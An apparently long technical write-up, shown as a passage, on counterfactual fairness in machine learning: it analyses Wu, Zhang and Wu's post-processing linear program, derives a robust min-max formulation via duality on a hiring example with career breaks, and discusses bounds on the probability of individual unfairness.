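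However, this search includes models that the data rule out. Suppose that 30% of women and 3% of men have taken a career break, and that a predictor hires exactly those who have not. For women without a break, the formula bounds the effect between −1 and 0, where −1 would mean that all of them would have taken a break had they been men. But without hidden confounding, only 3% of women would have taken a break had they been men. Since 70% of women have not taken a break, at most 3/70 of them would have done so as men, and the effect on them is at least −3/70, or about −0.04. The linear program in the previous section uses this information, so its bounds are often tighter.

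The looser formula has the advantage that, when the profile includes every mediator the predictor uses, its bounds depend only on the predictor's outputs and on which attributes S affects. These bounds remain valid even if a hidden confounder links S to the mediators, although the paper assumes that none exists.

### The linear program

The unknowns are the entries of the post-processing mapping P(ỹ | ŷ, pa_Y), where pa_Y stands for the predictor's inputs. Together with the base predictor, they determine the final rate of positive decisions for each combination of inputs:

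P(ỹ | pa_Y) = sum over ŷ of P(ŷ | pa_Y) × P(ỹ | ŷ, pa_Y).

Wu, Zhang and Wu choose the mapping as follows:

- minimise the expected 0–1 loss, which is the share of people for whom Ỹ differs from the true outcome Y,
- subject to, for every profile z, an upper bound on the effect of at most τ and a lower bound of at least −τ,
- with all entries between 0 and 1, and the entries for each combination of ŷ and pa_Y summing to 1.

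The bounds now refer to Ỹ instead of Ŷ. The loss is a weighted sum of the unknowns, with weights that come from the data. Requiring the largest of several terms to be at most τ is the same as requiring each term to be at most τ, so each profile contributes a list of linear constraints, even though a maximum is not itself linear. The problem therefore remains a linear program.

The constraints above differ from those in the published paper, which writes s− and s+ for s0 and s1. The paper applies the upper limit to the change from s− to s+ but the lower limit to the change from s+ to s−. *Achieving Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wu, 2020), a dissertation that includes the same method, has the same subscripts. But both texts define fairness only for the change from s− to s+, and the test for fairness that precedes the program also covers only that change.

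The reversed subscript is probably a slip, but taken literally it would make the two printed constraints the same condition whenever the profile contains all the predictor's inputs except S. Nobody with S = s+ could then have a rate more than τ above that of anyone with S = s− and the same a, but nothing would limit how far the rate for s− could exceed the rate for s+. The reported results satisfy both limits for the change from s− to s+, which suggests that the paper's code enforces both.

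Even with the right subscripts, the constraints can be severe. If the profile again includes every mediator, then among people with the same a, every rate for s1 must lie within τ of every rate for s0. Suppose τ = 0.05 and an employer hires half of the men with given qualifications, however many children they have. Its hiring rate for women with those qualifications must then be between 45% and 55% for every number of children. No two rates among people with the same a can differ by more than 2τ, so the mediators have almost no influence on the decision, and none at τ = 0.

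Leaving a mediator out of the profile relaxes this, because the constraints then apply only to an average over that mediator. The guarantee then also holds only for that average.

### Results on synthetic data

Wu, Zhang and Wu first tested the method on a known causal model with five binary variables, whose functions and input distributions they chose at random. They drew 100,000 records, using 80% for training and the rest for testing. The profile had two binary attributes, giving four groups.

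The bounds contained the true effect in all four groups. They were between 0.23 and 0.29 wide, and in one group the true effect, 0.145, equalled the lower bound.

The authors then trained a logistic regression and a support vector machine as base predictors, and compared their post-processing with two remedies from Kusner and colleagues. One remedy is to train the predictor only on attributes that S does not affect. Kusner and colleagues prove that such a predictor is counterfactually fair, but note that many problems offer few or no such attributes. In their example of predicting law students' grades, they believed that race and sex influenced every available score.

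The other remedy assumes that the noise in each attribute is additive, estimates it as the actual value minus the predicted value, and trains the predictor on these estimates.

The table gives the true effects in the four groups, which should lie between −0.05 and 0.05.

| Base model | Method | True effects | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 0.000, 1.000, 0.000, 1.000 | 60.4% |
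| Logistic regression | Unaffected attributes only | 0.000 in all groups | 56.6% |
| Logistic regression | Additive noise | −0.233, 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 59.7% |
| Logistic regression | Post-processing | 0.049, 0.049, 0.000, 0.048 | 62.5% |
| Support vector machine | None | 0.114, 0.762, −0.021, 1.000 | 65.8% |
| Support vector machine | Unaffected attributes only | 0.000 in all groups | 56.6% |
| Support vector machine | Additive noise | 0.174, 0.648, −0.021, 0.000 | 62.5% |
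| Support vector machine | Post-processing | 0.049, 0.049, 0.000, 0.048 | 62.5% |

Post-processing meets the threshold everywhere and is about six percentage points more accurate than the other fair method. In three of the four groups, it uses almost all of the tolerance.

The additive-noise method leaves large effects, and the earlier example with binary data illustrates why. Two thirds of women and one third of men have children. Subtracting these averages gives 1/3 for women with children, −2/3 for women without, 2/3 for men with children and −1/3 for men without. All four numbers are different, so the supposed noise reveals each applicant's sex and the predictor can still use it. More generally, the authors attribute the failure to assuming an additive model when the real one is not additive.

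### Results on Adult

The experiment on the Adult census data again used binary attributes. It used the PC algorithm, a standard method that looks for independences in the data, to learn the causal graph, with the constraint that sex and age come before education, marital status and type of employer, and that all of these come before income. The profile contained all of these attributes except sex and income. The comparison relies on the bounds, which the paper lists for four profiles, and the verdicts below apply τ = 0.05 to those bounds.

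| Method | Logistic regression: verdicts | Accuracy | Support vector machine: verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 unfair, 2 undecided | 77.2% | 2 unfair, 2 undecided | 77.4% |
| Unaffected attributes only | 4 fair | 66.9% | 4 fair | 66.9% |
| Additive noise | 2 unfair, 2 undecided | 73.9% | 4 unfair | 77.2% |
| Post-processing | 4 fair | 69.5% | 4 fair | 69.4% |

Wu, Zhang and Wu write that the bounds show a violation for the base models and the additive-noise method. This is true of each predictor as a whole, because one unfair profile is enough for a violation, but the bounds do not show unfairness for every profile in the table. For one profile, the bounds for the unadjusted logistic regression are 0.000 and 0.321, so that group may face no unfairness.

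Imposing fairness lowers accuracy by about eight percentage points here, and post-processing is only 2.5 points more accurate than discarding every attribute that sex affects. The narrow band of permitted rates is a likely reason. Since the closed-form bounds are loose, part of the loss may come from guarding against causal models that the data rule out.

The post-processed predictors reach only 70.4% accuracy on the training data, which is puzzling. About 76% of the people in the standard Adult data earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would be more accurate. That rule is also perfectly fair, so the linear program could have chosen it. Either income was coded or sampled differently, or the solver did not find the optimum, so the figures are not comparable with other results on Adult.

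Another oddity is that the paper gives 65,123 records, while Wu's dissertation gives 48,842, including 16,281 test records. The difference is exactly 16,281, so the paper's total may include the test records twice. The same record could then appear in both the training and test sets, though with so few binary attributes this should hardly change the accuracy.

### Why the base model hardly matters

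Post-processing gives nearly the same results for both base models. On the synthetic data, the post-processed test accuracies differ by 0.05 percentage points, although the base models' accuracies differ by more than five. The effects on the synthetic data are the same to three decimal places for both base models, as are the bounds on Adult.

This is because the mapping uses both the base model's prediction and the person's cell, meaning their combination of the predictor's inputs. A logistic regression or support vector machine gives everyone in a cell the same prediction, so the mapping can set the rate of positive decisions in that cell to any value from 0 to 1. If the best rate is 0.3, the mapping accepts 30% of the people in the cell, whether the base model accepted or rejected all of them.

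Both the loss and the constraints depend only on these final rates, so two base models with the same inputs lead to the same optimum, even if one of them guesses at random. The tiny remaining differences in accuracy could come from the random draws that turn rates into decisions.

This also explains how post-processing could make the logistic regression both fairer and more accurate. A logistic regression adds up the influence of its inputs, so it cannot represent every pattern across cells, whereas the linear program uses the true outcomes to choose a separate rate for each cell. The gain of 2.1 points measures the weakness of the base model, not how much accuracy is lost by imposing fairness. The support vector machine's loss of 3.4 points is a better indication of that.

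The base prediction would matter if it contained information that the mapping lacked. For example, a credit score may draw on payment records that the supplier does not share with the bank. The base prediction would also matter if there were too many cells to estimate a rate for each. Twenty binary inputs give more than a million cells, and most would contain few records or none. The mapping would then have to treat many cells alike and rely on the base model to distinguish between them.

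### Is it still post-processing?

The method does not change the base model or use its internals, so it fits the literal definition of post-processing. In practice, it trains a new classifier, which requires the predictor's inputs and records with true outcomes, the same data an organisation needs to train its own model. A bank without its own repayment records could not use the method to adjust a licensed score.

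A method that depends much more on its base model comes from Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. It adjusts numerical predictions, such as students' expected grades, without retraining and without true outcomes. Its main assumption is that one can calculate a student's underlying ability from the observed data. The adjustment then has two steps:

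1. Find the student's rank among students of the same group and ability, according to the base model.
2. Replace the prediction with the average, weighted by group size, of the predictions that hold this rank in each group at that ability.

For instance, suppose a girl's predicted grade is 12, which is higher than those of 70% of girls with her ability, and a boy with the same rank and ability has a predicted grade of 14. If the groups are equally large, both get a new prediction of 13. The base model still determines the order of students within each group and ability level, so the result will be poor if the base model is poor.

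Generali Lince and colleagues need no bounds because they define the counterfactual differently. Their hypothetical boy has the girl's ability but a fresh draw of all other influences, such as a distracting neighbour during homework. Their definition therefore doesn't involve the joint probability of actual and hypothetical values, which causes the trouble for Wu, Zhang and Wu. They divide ability into intervals and estimate the ranks within each one. They prove that the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of records used for the adjustment, so halving the guaranteed limit on unfairness takes about eight times as many records.

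Both methods require the protected attribute at decision time. The mapping of Wu, Zhang and Wu uses all the inputs of the base predictor, which include S in their formulation, so a bank that does not record its applicants' race could not apply it. The program still works if S is not an input, but it must then give men and women with the same file the same rate. If the profile contains every mediator, this reduces the permitted spread of rates among people with the same a from 2τ to τ.

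Using S also means that two applicants whose files differ only in sex may have different chances of being hired. Wu defines direct discrimination as less favourable treatment explicitly based on a protected attribute, and this difference nearly fits that definition. When the profile covers all the other inputs, the constraints limit the difference to τ, because b′ = b is one of the cases over which the maximum and minimum are taken. At τ = 0.05, a woman's chance could still be five percentage points lower than that of a man with an otherwise identical file.

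## The min-max problem, derived and solved on a small example

The post-processing program of Wu, Zhang and Wu adjusts a predictor using loose bounds on causal effects. The linear program in *PC-Fairness* gives tighter bounds but does not adjust the predictor. Wu and colleagues ended that paper with a suggestion for combining the two programs.

### The proposal

The suggestion is a few sentences long and appears in nearly the same words in the authors' reply to a reviewer. The inner problem maximises over P(r), which stands for the unknown causal model, and the outer problem minimises "both the loss function and the upper bound" over the post-processing mapping.

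Wu and colleagues did not say how to weigh the loss against the bound, or how to carry out two searches that depend on each other.

No published method appears to solve exactly this problem, though several are similar. Chikahara and colleagues and *Causal fairness under unobserved confounding* (2023) guard against a worst case, but they do so while training a new predictor. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* bounds the unfairness of a predictor without adjusting it. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* (2023) proposes a minimax game to relax the assumptions about the causal model, but the game does not maximise over every P(r) that fits the data.

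### An example with one mediator

In a constructed example small enough to solve by hand, an employer selects applicants, and S is 0 for women and 1 for men. The mediator M is 1 for applicants who have never taken a career break and 0 for those who have. M = 1 for 30% of women and 60% of men. There is no hidden confounder. The path S → M → Ỹ is unfair, and the group to protect is women who have taken a break, so the factual condition is S = 0 and M = 0.

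Each applicant belongs to one of four types, depending on whether they would take a break as a woman and whether they would take one as a man. Let x be the share who would take one only as a woman. Given x, the percentages above determine the other three shares.

| Break as a woman | Break as a man | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 − x |
| Yes | No | x |
| No | Yes | x − 0.3 |
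| No | No | 0.6 − x |

No share can be negative, so x lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The data say nothing more about it.

Let p0 be the final acceptance rate for women who have taken a break, p1 the rate for women who have not, and d = p1 − p0. If S changes to 1 along the unfair path only, a woman who has taken a break either keeps her rate p0 or moves to p1. She moves if she would not have taken a break as a man, and this is true of a fraction x/0.7 of the group. The effect is therefore

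effect = (x / 0.7) × d.

For d ≥ 0, the effect on women with a break lies between 3d/7 and 6d/7. An employer who accepts exactly the women without a break has d = 1, so the effect is between 43 and 86 percentage points.

### The general problem

In the general case, φ(ŷ, pa) is the probability of a positive final decision, given the base prediction ŷ and the predictor's inputs pa. An older kind of post-processing, which *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) analyses, makes this probability depend only on the base prediction and the protected attribute. With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, that leaves only four probabilities to choose.

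As in the earlier program, φ and the base predictor together give a final acceptance rate for each combination of inputs, here called g(pa), which is a weighted sum of the entries of φ. Each list of rules r determines the inputs pa⁰(r) that the predictor would receive if S were s0, and the inputs pa¹(r) that it would receive if S were s1 along the unfair paths only. The effect is

effect(φ, P) = (1 / P(o)) × sum of P(r) × [g(pa¹(r)) − g(pa⁰(r))] over all lists r that produce o.

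The lists no longer include a rule for the decision itself. The mapping makes the decision partly random, so no single rule describes it, but each g in the formula requires only an acceptance rate, which the employer chooses. This is Bellot's case of an unconfounded variable that appears in the question under only one setting at a time. All the remaining uncertainty is about the mechanisms that produce the predictor's inputs.

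With L(φ) for the expected loss, the proposal has two natural readings. The penalty form is

minimise L(φ) + λ × [max over P(r) of effect(φ, P)],

where λ is a weight that the owner picks. The threshold form is

minimise L(φ) subject to [max over P(r) of effect(φ, P)] ≤ τ.

In both forms, P(r) ranges over the distributions that reproduce the data.

If the causal model is fixed, the effect is a weighted sum of the entries of φ. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) studies fairness measures with this property, such as the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. If φ is fixed instead, the effect is a weighted sum of the P(r). When both vary, the effect contains products of unknowns, such as x × p1 in the example, so a linear solver can't solve the whole problem directly.

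The problem is still convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. For each causal model, the effect is a linear function of φ. The worst case is the maximum of these functions, so it is convex, and the mappings that keep it within the threshold form a convex set. The 0–1 loss is linear in φ, so the sum of the loss and the penalty is also convex.

### One linear program instead of two searches

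This is a problem in robust optimisation, where a decision must satisfy its constraints for every value of the uncertain parameters in a given set. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) shows how to remove the inner maximisation when that set has flat sides, which is true of the set of all P(r) that fit the data.

We use linear-programming duality. The data supply facts about P(r), each of which is an equation where the shares of certain lists r add up to an observed probability. We give each fact j a weight y_j, which may be negative, and let b_j be its observed probability. Let c(r) be the contribution of list r to the effect, which is the bracket in the formula above divided by P(o), or zero if r does not produce o. We require that, for every list r, the weights of the facts that include r add up to at least c(r).

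Multiply each of these inequalities by P(r) and add them all up. The right-hand sides add up to the effect. The left-hand sides add up to the sum of y_j × b_j, because the shares of the lists that belong to fact j add up to b_j. Hence

effect(φ, P) ≤ sum of y_j × b_j

for every causal model that fits the data. Any admissible weights thus give a ceiling on the effect, and the strong duality theorem says that the lowest such ceiling equals the maximum.

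In the example, three facts are enough: 70% of women have taken a break, 30% of women have not, and 60% of men have not. Call their weights u, v and w. Only people who would take a break as a woman but not as a man contribute to the effect, and they contribute d/0.7. The dual problem is

- minimise 0.7u + 0.3v + 0.6w,
- subject to u ≥ 0, u + w ≥ d/0.7, v ≥ 0 and v + w ≥ 0.

There is one inequality for each of the four types. For d ≥ 0, the best choice is u = v = 0 and w = d/0.7, which gives 0.6d/0.7 = 6d/7, the same maximum as before. The bound arises because only 60% of men have avoided a break, so the women who would have avoided one had they been men can make up at most 60% of applicants.

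The last step of Gorissen and colleagues is to drop the minimisation over the weights. If some set of weights gives a ceiling of at most τ, the lowest ceiling is at most τ as well, so it is enough for the solver to find one such set. The threshold form becomes

- minimise L(φ) over φ and y,
- subject to sum of y_j × b_j ≤ τ,
- for every list r, the weights of the facts to which r belongs adding up to at least c(r),
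- with every entry of φ between 0 and 1.

The contributions c(r) are linear in φ and the b_j are fixed numbers, so no products of unknowns remain and the problem is an ordinary linear program. The penalty form converts the same way, with λ × (sum of y_j × b_j) in the objective. The conversion is routine. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a two-step template and applies it to three kinds of uncertainty set.

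The price is size, because the program needs one inequality for every list r. The 1,024 lists of the hiring graph are no trouble, but larger graphs can have far too many. Gorissen and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids writing out all the inequalities:

1. Start with a few causal models and find the best mapping for those alone.
2. Run the inner maximisation for that mapping to find its worst causal model.
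3. If the effect in that model exceeds τ, add the model to the collection and repeat.

They report that this often finishes within a few rounds and can be faster than the dual. In the example, suppose τ = 0.3 and the collection contains only the model with x = 0.3. The largest permitted d is then 0.7. The inner maximisation finds the model with x = 0.6, where the effect is 0.6, twice the limit. With both models in the collection, d falls to 0.35, and no model violates the limit. Step 2 is the linear program that Wu and colleagues already had, so this is probably the easiest way to build the proposal on existing software.

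The dual version fails if sampling error leaves no P(r) that reproduces the observed proportions. The solver can then push the sum of y_j × b_j down without limit, so the dual has no lowest ceiling and every mapping, however unfair, meets the threshold. The owner should therefore check first that some causal model fits the data.

Loosening the constraints by a tolerance, as with sampling error earlier, also helps here. If each observed probability may be wrong by up to δ, the ceiling rises by δ times the sum of the absolute weights. For example, if the true share of men without a break could be 61% instead of 60%, the largest effect becomes 0.61d/0.7, and the largest permitted d falls from 0.35 to about 0.344.

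### What the limit costs in the example

To calculate the loss, let Y be whether an applicant would pass the probation period. Suppose 20% of women who have taken a break would pass, and 80% of women who have not. The base predictor accepts exactly those without a break, so Ŷ = M, and it is wrong about 20% of women in either case. For any acceptance rates, the error among women is

0.7 × (0.2 + 0.6 × p0) + 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.6 × p1) = 0.38 + 0.42 × p0 − 0.18 × p1.

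The employer can shrink d by raising p0 or by lowering p1. Raising p0 by one point adds 0.42 points of error, while lowering p1 by one point adds 0.18. Keeping p0 at 0 and lowering p1 therefore always adds less error, and the resulting error is 0.38 − 0.18d.

With τ = 0.3, the condition 6d/7 ≤ 0.3 gives d = 0.35 and an error of 0.317. The table compares this with the results under other assumptions about the causal model.

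| Assumption | Largest effect | Permitted d | Error among women |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on the effect | – | 1 | 0.200 |
| Nobody would take a break only as a man | 3d/7 | 0.70 | 0.254 |
| Breaks as a woman and as a man are independent | 3d/5 | 0.50 | 0.290 |
| Any model without hidden confounding | 6d/7 | 0.35 | 0.317 |
| Any model, even with a hidden confounder of S and M | d | 0.30 | 0.326 |
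| No unfair effect at all (τ = 0) | – | 0 | 0.380 |

The third row assumes that a person's two potential histories are independent, so knowing whether someone took a break as a woman does not help predict whether the same person would have taken one as a man. This assumption gives x = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the employer believed it, the error would be 0.29, so guarding against every other model lowers accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. No data could settle whether the belief is right, and if x is actually 0.6, the mapping with d = 0.5 has an effect of 0.43 instead of 0.3.

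The second row assumes that becoming a man never causes a career break, which is often easier to justify. This assumption sets one of the four shares to zero, which identifies x. Bellot shows that such assumptions keep a linear program linear because they only remove some of the unknowns. In one of Bellot's examples, an assumption of this kind lowers the upper bound on a counterfactual probability from 0.60 to 0.45.

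The fifth row matches the closed-form bound of Wu, Zhang and Wu. The min-max problem improves on it by only 0.9 percentage points here, but the gain can be much larger. In the earlier example of women without a career break, the closed form allowed an effect of −1, while the data allowed only about −0.04, so at τ = 0.3 the min-max problem would require no adjustment for that group.

The solution accepts fewer women and doesn't help those the limit is supposed to protect, since p0 stays at 0. The base predictor accepts 30% of women. The adjusted one accepts 35% of women without a break and none with one, which is 10.5% of all women, and at τ = 0 the employer rejects every woman.

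This happens because the example counts only the path through career breaks as unfair, so the effect compares women's acceptance rates with each other and not with men's. If the direct path S → Ỹ were also counted as unfair, the effect would depend on men's rates too, and rejecting all women while accepting many men would then violate the limit. A minimum acceptance rate for each group could also be added as a linear constraint.

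### Penalty or threshold

The penalty form behaves quite differently. For d between 0 and 1, its objective in the example is

0.38 − 0.18d + λ × 6d/7 = 0.38 + (6λ/7 − 0.18) × d.

This is a straight line in d, so its minimum is at one end. If λ is below 0.21, the best choice is d = 1 and the penalty changes nothing. If λ is above 0.21, the best choice is d = 0 and the unfair effect disappears. At 0.21 all values of d are equally good and the solver may return any of them, so no value of λ reliably leads to the compromise d = 0.35.

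Varying τ, on the other hand, reaches every point between the extremes. For τ up to 6/7, the error is 0.38 − 0.21τ, so each additional percentage point of tolerance lowers the error by 0.21 percentage points. The critical λ is the slope of this line.

A realistic problem has more groups and more combinations of inputs, so its trade-off curve has many straight pieces instead of one. As λ rises, the solution to the penalty form jumps from corner to corner of this curve and skips the pieces between them. If the pieces are short, the jumps may be too small to matter, but the owner doesn't know that in advance.

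Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a similar example from outside fairness. They minimise cos x on the interval from 0 to π/2 while requiring that sin x be at most some level between 0 and 1. If a penalty c × sin x, added to cos x, replaces the requirement, the solution is x = π/2 for c below 1 and x = 0 for c above 1. The first solution violates the requirement, and the second reduces sin x to 0, which is much lower than necessary.

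The cause of the jump is different, though. Their example is not convex, and even at the critical c only the two extremes are optimal. They show that in a convex problem, the constrained solution also minimises the penalised objective for the right coefficient. This holds for the employer too, since d = 0.35 is optimal at λ = 0.21, but so are infinitely many other values, because the objective is linear and has no curvature to make the optimum unique.

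Ramirez and colleagues also object to penalties for a reason that does not depend on the shape of the problem. A penalty coefficient has no meaning by itself, so it has to be found by trial and error. In an experiment that required half of a neural network's parameters to be zero, the search took seven training runs. A threshold has the units of the quantity it limits, and outsiders can check whether the predictor meets it. Lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement, as raising a threshold does, but it can look like routine tuning.

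They accept that a penalty suits a quantity that is only a preference. For example, an employer who regards fairness as one goal among several might use a penalty. But Wu and colleagues define a fair predictor by a threshold, so a constraint with that threshold fits their definition better, and it is no harder to solve.

### Why the upper bound is not enough

The proposal speaks of minimising the upper bound of the effect. Taken literally, this can reverse the discrimination instead of removing it.

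Suppose d is negative, so that the employer prefers women who have taken a break. The effect (x/0.7) × d is then negative in every causal model, and its largest value is the one closest to zero, 3d/7, which occurs at x = 0.3. In the penalty form, a negative upper bound lowers the objective, so it acts as a reward. The cheapest way to make d negative is to keep p1 at 0 and raise p0 to |d|, and the objective becomes

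0.38 + 0.42 × |d| − λ × 3|d|/7.

Once λ exceeds 0.98, this falls as |d| grows, and the optimum jumps from d = 0 to d = −1. The employer then accepts exactly the women who have taken a break and is wrong about 80% of women. The effect lies between −6/7 and −3/7, so its largest possible size is 6/7, the same as under the base predictor.

The threshold form does not reward such a reversal, but it does not prevent one either. If the base predictor already had d = −1, its upper bound of −3/7 would satisfy the constraint for any positive τ, so the program would leave the predictor unchanged.

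Since Wu and colleagues define fairness by the absolute effect, the mention of the upper bound alone is probably shorthand. The repair is to require both

- max over P(r) of effect(φ, P) ≤ τ, and
- max over P(r) of −effect(φ, P) ≤ τ.

Each line gets its own dual weights, so the program roughly doubles in size and stays linear. The penalty form adds an unknown t, requires both maxima to be at most t, and minimises L(φ) + λt. In the example, the penalty is then 6|d|/7 for either sign of d, and the optimal d is never negative.

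### Several groups

Protecting several groups requires a pair of constraints for each. The worst causal model for one group may differ from the worst model for another, and the two may contradict each other. Gorissen and colleagues explain that guarding against both is no more cautious than requiring every constraint to hold in every possible model. That requirement already means each constraint must hold in its own worst model, whatever happens to the others there.

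This is no longer true if the owner penalises the sum of the groups' worst effects. Because each effect is maximised separately, the sum can be larger than any single causal model could produce, and the mapping would then lose accuracy to prevent an impossible situation.

The choice of groups can matter more than how tight the bounds are. In the example, the average effect for all women is identifiable. Changing S along the unfair path would raise the share of women without a break from 30% to 60%, so the effect is 0.3d. The base predictor, with d = 1, just meets τ = 0.3 for all women, but its effect on those who have taken a break could be as large as 0.86.

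Now suppose the employer also protects women who have not taken a break. Some of them might have taken one if they had been men, which would have lowered their chance of being accepted. Their effect is −d × (x − 0.3)/0.3, which lies between −d and 0. Keeping its size within 0.3 requires d ≤ 0.3, which raises the error from 0.317 to 0.326. The closed-form bound gives the same result, so the more elaborate method has no advantage in this example when both groups are protected.

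When several mappings have the same loss and the same worst-case effect, their effects can still differ in the other causal models. Gorissen and colleagues describe a second optimisation that chooses among such mappings by improving the result in a more typical model while keeping the worst case at its optimal value. For example, an owner could minimise the effect that would occur if a person's two potential histories were independent.

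### Where the linear program breaks down

The derivation needs the set of possible P(r) to have flat sides. As with the bounds, this can fail when the graph makes certain rules independent, because products of unknowns then appear. In the example, sex is independent of the four types, but the sides stay flat because the distribution of sex is known directly from the data, so each product has only one unknown factor.

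*A General Method for Deriving Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* (Sachs, Jonzon and colleagues, 2020) describes a class of graphs in which the data always impose only linear constraints. In these graphs, the variables can be split into an earlier and a later set. All arrows between the sets run from earlier to later, no hidden confounder links the two sets, and all variables within a set share a hidden confounder. The hiring graph fits if sex and qualifications form the earlier set and children and strength the later one, provided that something unobserved may affect both children and strength. If the owner knows that nothing does, the constraints become non-linear, so this extra knowledge makes the problem harder.

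The owner can ignore such knowledge, which preserves the guarantee of fairness but may reduce accuracy more than necessary. Using the knowledge makes only the inner maximisation harder. The effect is still linear in φ for each causal model, so the worst case is still convex in φ, whatever the shape of the set of models. According to *The Causal Marginal Polytope for Bounding Treatment Effects* (2022), independence constraints lead to polynomial programs, for which some guarantees of optimality still exist. The owner could therefore use the step-by-step method, adding one bad causal model at a time, with a polynomial solver for the inner search.

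Such a solver does not have to finish. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* describes Autobounds as producing certified bounds that tighten as it runs. If the certified upper limit is below τ when time runs out, the mapping is safe. Otherwise, the owner learns either that the mapping violates the threshold in some model or that the question is still open.

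Continuous variables are a more serious obstacle, as they were for the bounds. The mapping φ also becomes a function of the continuous inputs instead of a table of numbers. Binning the inputs makes the program finite again, but the guarantee then covers only the binned model. Finer bins describe people better but leave fewer records to estimate each rate from.

The severity of this conflict for the min-max problem is unknown. Generali Lince and colleagues prove, for their own method of post-processing numerical predictions, that the adjusted predictor's error approaches that of the ideal fair predictor at the same slow rate as its unfairness shrinks, and that no other method could do better for the same class of problems.

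The last difficulty arises when the factual condition includes the new decision, as when an employer wants to know how many of the women it rejects would have been accepted as men. Who is rejected depends on φ, so P(o) is no longer a fixed number and the effect becomes a ratio of two expressions in φ. The question also involves the same woman's decision under two settings of S, so the acceptance rates alone no longer determine the answer.

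Consider women who have taken a break, with p0 = 0.2, p1 = 0.5 and x = 0.6. The employer could draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each applicant and accept her if it is below her rate. Of the rejected women, 6/7 would have had the higher rate as men, and (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8 of these would have been accepted with the same random number, so the effect is 0.32. If the employer instead made a fresh draw in the hypothetical case, the effect would be 6/7 × 0.5 + 1/7 × 0.2 = 0.46. The mapping is the same in both cases, so the effect has no definite value until the owner specifies how the random draw works.

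With a single draw and a fixed threshold τ, multiplying both sides by the ratio's denominator sometimes removes the ratio. Here the requirement becomes (6/7) × (p1 − p0) ≤ τ × (1 − p0), which is linear again. This does not work for the penalty form, which has no fixed τ on the other side, or for comparisons between two groups with different denominators.

Ordinary fairness constraints run into the same problem. One example is equality of false discovery rates, the share of accepted people whose true outcome is negative. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) notes that such constraints can be non-convex and replaces them with linear ones that an algorithm can handle. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) combines two ratio constraints with a linear one, and reports that its method keeps all three within the desired limits with close to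 the best possible accuracy. Neither method searches over causal models. Bellot's open cases include ratios with a variable denominator when the unknown distributions of two separate groups of variables are still multiplied together, so a general solution would have to handle products and ratios at once.

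## Penalising an upper bound on individual unfairness

Chikahara and colleagues train a classifier with a penalty on worst-case unfairness, which is close to the penalty form of the min-max problem. However, they measure unfairness by the share of people whose decision would change, rather than by the average change in a group. They also don't need a solver to find the worst case, because it is a formula in two acceptance rates.

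### How an average can hide opposite effects

An average unfair effect of zero over the whole population doesn't mean that everyone is treated fairly. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) limits this average. According to Chiappa and Gillam's summary, the method approximates the unfair effect and optimises the model while keeping that effect within a small range. If there are no hidden confounders and no recanting witness, the average can be calculated from the data without assuming a form for the functions.

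*Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence* (Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri, 2026) gives an example of a university that wants to admit applicants who will graduate. The protected attribute may influence admission only through the applicant's choice of department. The table scales this example to 150 applicants.

| Department | Group | Applicants | Would graduate | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
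| A | 1 | 90 | 50% | 0 |
| B | 0 | 40 | 25% | 0 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 100% | 10 |

Belonging to group 1 instead of group 0 lowers the chance of admission by 50 percentage points in department A and raises it by 100 points in department B. Two thirds of the applicants choose A, so the average effect is zero. By discriminating in opposite directions in the two departments, the university achieves a graduation rate of five sixths among admitted students, compared with at most one half under a policy that treats both groups alike within each department.

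Yang and colleagues choose admission rates with a linear program that maximises success for a fixed number of admissions. They compare a constraint on each department with a constraint on only the average. Under the average constraint, the best policy almost always discriminates within departments, even if nobody intends this. The gain is larger when group and department are strongly related and when success rates differ more between departments.

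Comparing admission rates within each department can reveal this discrimination. But when there are many departments with few applicants in each, the comparison needs statistical tests that are known to be hard. If a mediator lies on an unfair path, even perfect tests may miss discrimination, because opposite effects can then occur among people with identical records.

### The probability of individual unfairness

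The path-specific counterfactual effect compares two decisions, one with S = 0 throughout and one with S = 1 along the unfair paths only. Chikahara and colleagues define the probability of individual unfairness (PIU) as the probability that these two decisions differ for the same person. For yes-or-no decisions, the PIU equals the average absolute size of the individual effects, so positive and negative effects cannot cancel.

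If the PIU is zero, the path-specific counterfactual effect is zero for every factual condition o, however detailed. This is the strictest version of Wu and colleagues' criterion, which *Accurate and Fair Machine Learning based on Causality* (Chikahara, 2022) expresses as a zero average effect for every combination of S and the other attributes.

A small PIU gives much less protection. The people whose decisions differ could all belong to the same group, so the effect on a group can be as large as the PIU divided by the group's share of the population. With a PIU of 5%, the effect on a group that makes up 5% of applicants could be 1. To keep the effect within 0.1 for every group that makes up at least 10% of applicants, the PIU must be at most 1%.

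The PIU depends on both decisions for the same person, so one can estimate only the two acceptance rates, p for the first decision and q for the second.

### A bound from two acceptance rates

Let m be the share of people who would be accepted in both cases. Then a share p − m would be accepted only in the first case and q − m only in the second, so

PIU = p + q − 2m.

The share m cannot exceed p or q, and it cannot be less than 0 or less than p + q − 1. Hence

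|p − q| ≤ PIU ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q).

This is the exact range if only p and q are known. Chikahara and colleagues prove it in an appendix, but they train with a looser upper bound. If the two decisions were independent, m would be pq and the PIU would be p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Their theorem states that, whatever the true dependence,

PIU ≤ 2 × [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

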